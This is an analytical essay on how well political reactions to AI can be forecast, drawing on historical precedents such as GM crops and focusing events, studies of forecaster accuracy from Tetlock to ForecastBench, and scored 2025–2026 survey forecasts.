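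Judging by past regulation, an observer in 1985 might well have expected the opposite, an American crackdown. *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), by the political scientist David Vogel, shows that from the 1960s through the 1980s American rules on health and environmental risks were often stricter than European ones.

By 1990 the EU had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, over American objections, and had adopted separate rules for releasing genetically modified organisms. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness. The first large shipments of modified soybeans reached Europe that autumn. *Worlds Apart?* (1999), by George Gaskell and colleagues, compared European and American attitudes toward modified food and linked European hostility partly to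 lower trust in regulators.

A good forecast of the split between European and American reactions to genetically modified crops was possible by late 1996, though probably not ten years earlier. It would have relied more on the mad cow crisis than on the crops. The crops were the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so no one could have predicted the split by studying the technology alone. A forecaster of reactions to AI would similarly track what regulators in any field have recently got wrong and whether the public still believes them.

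### How often a shock leads to a law

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984. Thomas Birkland's stricter definition requires the event to be sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal possible harm, affect a definable place or group, and become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Birkland calls such events only "potential" focusing events because no one can know in advance how much attention they will get.

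In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 had dramatic, visible effects, and it ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island did less to change the law, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and an already highly polarized political dispute. DeLeo and colleagues add that many disasters never produce the mobilization that changes an agenda, and that a single event seldom opens the way for reform. More often, experience with a problem builds up over several events.

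No general rate exists for how often focusing events lead to laws, but two large comparisons suggest that people overestimate it. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined 85 countries between 2007 and 2015. Governments had rated their own progress on 22 disaster-prevention activities from 1 to 5, and the paper compared changes in these ratings with the number and severity of earlier disasters. About three quarters of the countries reported improvement, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not improve more, and if anything improved slightly less. Someone who studied only the badly hit countries would have seen widespread improvement and might have attributed it to the disasters. Governments may overrate their own progress, and the ratings do not count laws, so the result is stronger evidence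 about preparedness than about legislation.

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers more than 20,000 gun bills introduced in the 50 American states between 1990 and 2014, of which nearly 3,200, or about 16%, passed. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the state introduced 15% more gun bills. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions doubled. There was no significant effect on laws that tightened restrictions, or on either kind of law where Democrats were in control. A forecaster who expected mass shootings to lead to gun control would have been wrong about the direction of the laws, even though legislators did give guns more attention. Similarly, knowing which party controls the legislature and what it already wanted may be more useful for forecasting the response to an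 AI accident than knowing how bad the accident was.

The main political effects of AI may come from gradual changes, such as job losses that build up over several years, rather than from accidents. Such losses would not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and DeLeo and colleagues think Covid-19 did not meet it either. The virus emerged less suddenly than an earthquake, it was not confined to one place, and officials knew of it before the public did. Congress still passed eleven laws on it between March and August 2020. The first, worth $8.3 billion, took two days from introduction to signature. Nearly all the laws paid for relief, testing or care, or loosened the rules of existing programs, and none aimed to prevent the next pandemic. If mass unemployment from AI developed in the same way, this precedent would suggest fast, expensive relief and much less action on its cause.

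### Robots and votes

The closest thing to a measured electoral effect of automation comes from industrial robots. In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied survey respondents in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the labor market before robots arrived, because a worker who lost a factory job to a robot may now be driving a van. To measure each person's exposure, they combined this estimate with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers allowed for nativism, cultural traditionalism and the effects of globalization.

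Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) compared local labor markets in *Political Machinery: Did Robots Swing the 2016 US Presidential Election?* and found that Donald Trump gained more support where companies had installed more robots, after allowing for trade and offshoring. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election.

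That conclusion requires only a small effect, because Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point. Anything else that moved one voter in a hundred could also have decided them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that automation moved some votes toward Trump than that it determined who won.

Other voters gain from technology. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022), Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers from 1997 to 2017. Digital technology raised the pay of workers with a medium or high level of education, and those who benefited became more likely to vote, and to vote for the Conservatives or the party in power. A new technology can therefore stabilize politics as well as disrupt it, depending on who gains.

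These findings are hard to extrapolate to transformative AI. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that one more robot per thousand American workers, about the whole increase between 1993 and 2007, lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. A technology that lowered that share by ten points would have 50 times the effect on employment, and no one has data on how votes change over such a range. Voters might respond in proportion to the job losses, or hardly respond until the losses reached some threshold and then respond suddenly. Robots also displaced mainly factory workers in particular regions, while language models can do much of the work of well-educated office workers in large cities, who have different political loyalties and more influence.

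These studies also don't measure policy on automation. Radical-right parties campaigned mostly on immigration and national identity, which fits Gallego and Kurer's suggestion that displaced workers often blame something other than machines. The robot studies therefore give some reason to expect AI job losses to help anti-establishment parties, but almost no reason to expect laws against AI.

### Whether AI belongs with earlier technologies

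Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for reasoning from the past. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, divides the path from invention to social effect into four stages: new methods, products built on them, early use by individuals, and adaptation by whole organizations. It uses the electrification of factories as the model for how slowly the last stage can go. If AI follows the same path, its effects will be gradual even if its capabilities advance quickly, and legislatures, courts and agencies will have time to react in their usual ways.

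This makes ordinary politics a fair guide to the pace of the reaction, but not to its content. AI as Normal Technology says that what AI's social effects will be in three to five years "is anyone's guess", and it declines to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 because political choices could lead to very different futures. It also concedes that if its view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. A forecaster who finds the paper persuasive should still keep some probability that its precedents all fail at once.

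The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* examines precedents for government control. It calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. In American history, some attempts at control were narrowed or abandoned, while others lasted. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, then retreated after court rulings and changes in executive policy. But terrorism with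 dynamite helped bring about a lasting expansion of federal surveillance, and controls on nuclear weapons have survived for decades, partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain.

Kapoor and Narayanan chose these cases to argue against extraordinary measures, so the cases can't be used to calculate a base rate. Their explanation of why governments take such measures is more useful for forecasting. Making society more resilient to AI misuse takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the US federal government is bad at all of this. A president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This is a reason to expect the interventions they oppose. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models meets at least two of their three criteria, since it came from the executive branch alone and cut off users who had done nothing wrong.

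*AI is not normal technology*, an essay by the pseudonymous oliviahelens, is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. oliviahelens thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. But AI's effects could arrive gradually at first and still exceed those of every earlier technology, so a slow start does not put AI in the same class as electricity.

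The precedents would be a weaker guide to AI that advanced quickly or could do most jobs. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, which was quick for a law of that size. If AI changed substantially every few months, a law written at that pace would address a situation that no longer existed, and governments might turn to emergency powers, as they did in 2020. When robots displaced factory workers, most voters kept their jobs and the displaced workers could look for other kinds of employment. A technology able to do most jobs could leave a majority of voters worse off, a situation the robot studies did not cover.

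These arguments are good reasons to trust the precedents less, but they give little support to any particular prediction, because a majority who lose out might vote for a ban, a generous income for everyone, or a war on an unrelated scapegoat. Someone who rejects the historical comparisons should therefore expect a wider range of outcomes, yet people who reject them often predict one outcome with confidence.

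In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) doubt that evidence can settle the dispute between those they call "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who do not. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far into the past and future one can sensibly reason, and whether technological growth will accelerate, hold steady or stall.

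Both those who expect progress to keep accelerating and their critics have extrapolated badly. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such reasoning, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92% and still rising.

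For political forecasts, the dispute may matter less than Fisher and Severini suggest. Governments can react to what AI does without deciding whether it is intelligent, and forecasters can measure the speed of adoption each year. Their point about time spans is harder to dismiss because the choice of span raises the reference class problem. The precedents are many ordinary technologies if we look back 50 years, but two great transitions if we look back 10,000. They also observe that belief in AGI's inevitability encourages states and companies to race for it, so the choice of precedent can affect the politics.

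### Testing forecasts by analogy

People who forecast from precedent usually argue from a single case, as Klee did. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested a more careful procedure in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). Experts list as many similar past cases as they can, rate how similar each is to the present one, and say which possible outcome each case points to. An administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, so the experts cannot adjust it to fit their hunches.

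Green and Armstrong gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between countries over water, and asked them to predict which of several possible decisions the parties made. Random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. Experts using their unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, and forecasts based on structured analogies were right 46% of the time. That rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

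The last group may have known more or had easier cases, so the procedure may not fully explain its success. Still, the result suggests that a panel on AI regulation should include people who have worked on reactor licensing or European crop approvals, along with AI specialists. However, the test conflicts were small and familiar in kind, with a short list of possible outcomes. There is no such list for transformative AI, and even its closest analogies are not very similar to it.

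The procedure also lets the experts choose the cases. Green and Armstrong later applied it to global warming, which they compared with earlier alarms about the environment and public health. They concluded that this alarm would also prove false. A climate scientist would have objected to the comparison before any rating began, arguing that forecasts of warming rest on well-tested physics.

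## How accurate political forecasters have been

Green and Armstrong's experts did little better than chance when they used unaided judgment, but that test covered only eight conflicts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already run a much larger test, asking experts to predict events and then waiting, often for years, to see who was right.

### Expert Political Judgment

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock recruited about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and others whose work involved forecasting. They made roughly 28,000 predictions, mostly about the next one to five years. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, a typical question listed three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10.

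Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner summarized the results in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were the most accurate. According to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, specialists did about as well as professionals from other fields. Both groups overestimated the probability of change, and specialists overestimated it more. Forecasters could make the same error about an AI ban or treaty, since either would be a change.

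Commentators have sometimes made the experts sound worse than they were. In a later study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that the book showed experts had trouble beating base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, but not that they were no better than dart-throwing chimps. Of these categories, changes of policy are the closest to political reactions to AI. According to Collins's *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock was harder on experts than they might deserve, because he left out easy questions, on which experts might have done much better than the public. That may be a reason to think better of experts, but it does not help much with AI policy, where most of the interesting questions are hard.

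Tetlock also classified the experts by how they thought, using Isaiah Berlin's terms. "Hedgehogs" explained most events with one big idea and were quick to call outcomes certain or impossible. "Foxes" drew on many smaller ideas and often added caveats. The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes did better than guessing and sometimes better than extrapolation, though not by much. Ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not separate the good forecasters from the bad.

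The two groups also reacted differently to their mistakes. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that the technology industry controls AI policy. The analyst thinks a strict AI law has a 20% chance of passing if this theory is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. If the law passes, Bayes' theorem requires the analyst's confidence in the theory to fall to

(0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.16 / 0.28 ≈ 57%

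LeCompte reports that when their forecasts failed, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 19% of the amount the theorem required, and foxes by 59%. At those rates, a hedgehog would still be about 76% sure of the theory, and a fox about 67%. When their forecasts succeeded, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change, so they would tend to grow more confident even if events favored neither side. Overconfident experts were also more prominent in the media. If commentary on AI follows the same pattern, the best-known predictions about its politics may be worse than average.

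### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which outperformed the others in both of the first two years and also ran experiments on its volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports results for the 199 questions that closed in those two years, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training.

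The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and to receive training or not. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. The original superforecasters were the 60 best forecasters from the first year, the top 2%, whom the researchers put in five teams of their own for the second year.

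The average Brier scores below are from the second year and cover questions that stayed open at least a month. The project used the doubled scale, on which a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
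| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training reduced the scores of people working alone by 8%, and teamwork reduced those of untrained people by 18%. The size of the team effect depends on the measure, and Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* put it at about 10%. Superforecasters scored 32% lower than ordinary trained teams, within the 25–40% range that Tetlock and colleagues later gave for the benefit of selecting them.

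Selection does not explain all of that gap. Superforecasters also had each other as teammates, and they made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The 32% therefore reflects talent, teammates and effort, and we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed. The top 2% were probably not just lucky in the first year, because their scores did not fall back toward the average in the second. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found that the best forecasters reasoned well in general, knew more about politics, were more open-minded and changed their forecasts more often.

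The table also shows how much accuracy depends on being close to the event. Superforecasters in the first week of a question scored 0.25, about the same as untrained people working alone in the last week, who scored 0.26. The questions were open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Over a few months, waiting therefore improved a forecast about as much as talent, teamwork and training did together. People forecasting the politics of the 2030s can't wait if they want their forecasts to be useful now.

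The project combined the individual forecasts with an algorithm that gave some forecasters more weight, discounted older forecasts and pushed the result away from 50%. This last step is called extremizing. A common formula for it is

p* = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average forecast and a is a number greater than 1. If a is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. Extremizing makes sense when each forecaster has only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly. If several people reach 70% from different evidence, someone who had all of it would probably be more confident than any of them. If they reached 70% by reading the same article, extremizing merely exaggerates what the article said. Forecasters of AI politics share many of their sources, so they should probably extremize less.

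Even good forecasters did badly on some rare events. In September 2011 the tournament organizers asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without a death. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, where higher is worse, roughly as if they had said 15% throughout. Untrained people working alone scored 1.31, which corresponds to about 19%. The trained teams' method was sensible and helped them on most questions, but a forecaster who applies it to the chance of an AI accident and a crackdown can expect similar misses occasionally.

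### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked small groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, to forecast 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last forecasts came due in 2022. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 countries and other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test. The 1997 group also judged how likely 40 border changes were, whether by war, negotiation or secession. Tetlock and colleagues compared the specialists on each topic with the other participants and with a rule that assigned every case the base rate as its probability. The Brier scores here are on the scale from 0 to 1.

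| Topic and horizon | Cases that changed | Base-rate rule | Specialists | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

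On nuclear proliferation, specialists tied with the base rate at five years but clearly beat it at 10 and 25. On borders, they beat it at all three horizons, though narrowly at 25 years, but did no better than the non-specialists at any horizon. The base-rate rule was harder to beat than it looks, because the researchers calculated the rates afterward from what had happened, and nobody could have known them in 1988 or 1997.

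These results are better evidence that long-range skill is possible than that it is common. The study included only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Anyone who was right about those three countries would have looked impressive. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

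The contrast between proliferation and border changes may be more useful for AI than the scores. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a short checklist could reproduce most of what the proliferation specialists knew. It would cover whether a country has an active weapons program, whether it feels its existence is threatened, whether allies can reassure it and whether pressure or aid can stop it. Border changes have no equally good checklist. Some political reactions to AI may resemble proliferation. A government that wants to build its own advanced AI needs computing capacity, staff and money, which take time to assemble and are hard to hide completely. A ban after an accident needs no such preparation, so a forecaster would have fewer early signs to look for.

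The participants also had to work out how risk accumulates. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, independently of the others, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If the risk of an event is constant, a 10% chance in each five-year period comes to 41% over 25 years. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised their estimates too little for the longer horizons, although the proliferation specialists came closest to this calculation. The risk of a drastic reaction to AI would probably rise as AI became more capable, in which case people who make this error would underestimate it even more.

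A good forecasting record can depend heavily on a catastrophe not happening. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. The specialists scored better because no one used one, but they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73, if someone had. For such questions, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(p) when an event with forecast probability p happens. A forecast of 1% would then score 4.6 and a forecast of 10% would score 2.3, a much wider gap than between their Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.81. A government worried about the worst political outcomes of AI would have good reason to penalize dismissive forecasts this way.

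### Errors about AI progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested people on AI itself. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, which the institute reviews in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

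Superforecasters and experts both underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Three questions were about language models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

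The same wave of progress in AI lay behind all four mistakes, so they were not independent. The participants were too optimistic about green energy, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, although the groups' median forecasts were much more accurate than those of a typical member. On AI progress, extending the trend would have been more accurate than expecting a slowdown.

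An underestimate like this does more damage to some political forecasts than to others. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress 9.7% and another gives it 24.6%, borrowing the averages above purely for illustration. With the conditional chances from the earlier example of a major AI law, they would put the chance of the law at 28% and 34%, which is hardly worth arguing about. Now suppose the event is a government takeover of AI companies, with a 30% chance if progress is rapid and a 1% chance if it is not. The two forecasts become

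0.097 × 0.30 + 0.903 × 0.01 ≈ 4%

0.246 × 0.30 + 0.754 × 0.01 ≈ 8%

The second is twice the first, although the forecasters agree completely about politics. Errors about AI progress therefore distort forecasts of drastic reactions the most, because such reactions are unlikely unless AI advances fast. These errors also affect timing. Someone who expects a capability in 2035 when it arrives in 2028 will predict the response of the wrong president and legislature, perhaps in the wrong economic conditions.

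Readers also cannot tell from short-term accuracy whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk from AI.

### Language models as forecasters

Tournaments need many skilled people, whereas a language model can answer thousands of questions cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute compares human forecasters with language models on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Its "dataset questions" come from series such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict, and its "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

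In October 2025 the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, behind superforecasters at 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked first. It splits each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had reported that superforecasters had a clear lead on those questions.

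"Indistinguishable" here means the data do not rule out equal accuracy. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so there is almost no reason to think its accuracy differs from the superforecasters'. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so equal accuracy is less certain for them.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' work, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of different questions to compare them with newer models. They also made few updates and worked largely alone, without the teamwork that improved accuracy in the original tournament. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but these objections are sound. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat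 a team of the best bots in head-to-head contests on the forecasting site Metaculus in each of four quarters up to mid-2025, though one of those leads was not statistically significant. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these results are weak evidence of how people compare with the systems of 2026.

Copying is a bigger problem for AI politics. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for market questions, and a model can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from August 2026, recalculated the scores and found that no forecaster, human or AI, had clearly beaten those prices after adjusting for the number of forecasters tested. Matching a busy market is still an achievement if the model can't see the price. But many questions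 about AI politics have no market or only a few traders, so a model has no reliable price to copy.

### Questions outside the tested range

Some forecasts about AI politics are much like the ones these studies tested. Whether a legislature will pass a particular AI bill before next summer is an ordinary tournament question, and skilled teams should do about as well on it as they did on Berlusconi's resignation. But we can't assume they would do as well on whether the United States will nationalize an AI company by 2040, because that question is less like those in the studies.

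Most of the evidence covers periods too short to show how accurately people can forecast political reactions to transformative AI. The Good Judgment Project's questions closed within 14 months, and Tetlock's early experts seldom looked beyond five years. The 25-year forecasts did look far enough ahead, but the researchers picked subjects on which less than a quarter of the cases would change in that time, whereas political reactions to transformative AI might change within months.

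Nationalization is also rare, and it takes many questions to tell good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. Suppose each event has a 3% chance, and one forecaster always says 3% while another always says 1%. The better forecaster's expected lead in Brier score is only 0.0004 per question. It would take about 1,160 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error, compared with 84 in the earlier example of forecasts of 70% and 90%. There will never be 1,160 independent cases of governments deciding whether to take over AI companies.

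Political reactions to transformative AI are also hard to forecast because the situation is new. Tetlock's experts could study earlier elections, coups and nuclear programs, but nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when machines can do most jobs. Among these studies, the AI questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closest to testing forecasters on something new. Superforecasters had proved themselves on ordinary geopolitics, yet they gave the actual AI results less than half the probability that the subject experts did.

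## Forecasts of AI politics that can now be checked

Few forecasts of political reactions to AI specified a date that has already passed, and the best documented of those that did is a single survey question. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament scored participants on their forecasts of AI progress, but not on forecasts of political reactions to it.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and kept 421 people's answers. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. The actual figure was 0.625%.

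An error of 1.4 percentage points is large for this measure. AI Digest (2025) noted that in April 2025 about 2% of Gallup's respondents named crime and about 2% named education, while 1% each named abortion, terrorism and taxes. The median forecaster therefore expected that within a year about as many Americans would name technology as had named crime. A forecaster who repeated the starting value of about 0.4% would have been off by 0.2 points.

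The same people did much better on what AI would be able to do. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
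| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of the accuracy on benchmarks was luck. The nearly perfect 40% forecast combines responses from before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from afterward was about 10% too high.

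Respondents expected total revenue to grow to 3.4 times its starting value. Their error was partly due to an outdated figure for OpenAI in that starting value. Revenue still grew 4.8-fold from a corrected base of $6.4 billion, while many of the respondents who gave reasons had assumed it would double or triple.

Slower adoption than expected cannot explain why respondents overestimated public concern about AI, because companies and consumers spent nearly twice as much on it as the median forecast. In the simple chain from capability to official action, respondents were roughly right about capability, too cautious about adoption, and wrong to expect so much of the next step, in which people notice AI's effects and start to worry about them.

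The respondents were not typical of the public or of political forecasters. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters thought the chance of such machines leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was above 10%. People with these views might well expect everyone else to adopt them soon.

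Their stated reasons give that suspicion some support. Epoch AI reports that some who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to make AI a more prominent issue. Most others seem to have picked a round number such as 1% or 2% because they thought concern would grow but stay small. The forecasts above 5% depended on an employment shock that was not visible by the end of 2025, so the survey did not test whether such a shock would raise the salience of AI.

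But people with strong views about AI did not always make this mistake. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the organization's staff who forecast under their own names, including Kokotajlo, did particularly well on the salience question, expecting a smaller rise than the median respondent. Staff could choose whether to reveal their names, so this sample may overstate how accurate the staff were overall.

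Other groups' forecasts on the same question were also too high, though by less. In February 2025, four forecasters on Metaculus had a median of 1.35%, and ten in a Metaculus contest for a Harvard student group arrived at 1.24%. In December 2024, the odds on *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* implied a median just above 1%, with an 18% chance of a figure over 5%. Because all these forecasts were of the same number, their errors count as one failed test rather than four.

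Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On public concern, 73% of the 111 valid ranges contained the answer, compared with 58% on revenue. Most people who gave a valid range on public concern therefore allowed for an outcome as low as the real one, even though the median forecast was three times too high. About two thirds of the people who answered the question gave no valid range, and they may have been less careful.

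The Gallup measure is imprecise at such low percentages. Gallup interviews roughly 1,000 adults a month, so 0.625% over four months is about 25 people, and the starting value of 0.38% is about 15. Sampling error alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in eight. Gallup also publishes whole percentages, with an asterisk for anything under 0.5%, so the average depends on what value the organizers give to an asterisk. No one can therefore be sure that public concern rose at all in 2025, although a forecast of 2%, or about 80 people, was still too high. The question is also open-ended, so someone afraid of losing a job to AI may answer "jobs".

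The survey also asked about decisions by a company, OpenAI. Respondents gave a 60% chance that it would raise its rating of the cybersecurity risk from its models, 65% for the risk from models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. In mid-2025, though, AI Digest had planned to leave the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks unresolved because OpenAI had rewritten its framework. Without that question, the average is 0.14, so whether the record looks good or useless depends on one ruling by the organizers.

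### Public opinion in 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on January 25. One of its public-opinion questions concerns the share of Americans who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, minus the share who think the reverse, in the last comparable YouGov poll of the year. The starting value was −11 points, which matches the 25% and 36% reported in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

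Traders on Manifold, a prediction site that uses mostly play money, bet on the same question in *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*. In April 2026 they gave a negative result about an 86% chance. The most likely range was −20 to −10, at 27%, and they gave a result below −30 an 11% chance.

The rules accept two wordings, and which one is used could decide the answer. The second asks whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected those effects to be mostly or entirely negative and 16% mostly or entirely positive, a balance of −31. Opinion may have worsened by 20 points in seven months, or the new wording may account for much of the change. YouGov asked about the effects on society again on November 5, within the period that counts (*Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?*,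 2026). If that poll or a similar one is used to settle the question and its result is close to March's, the winning range will be the one traders gave an 11% chance.

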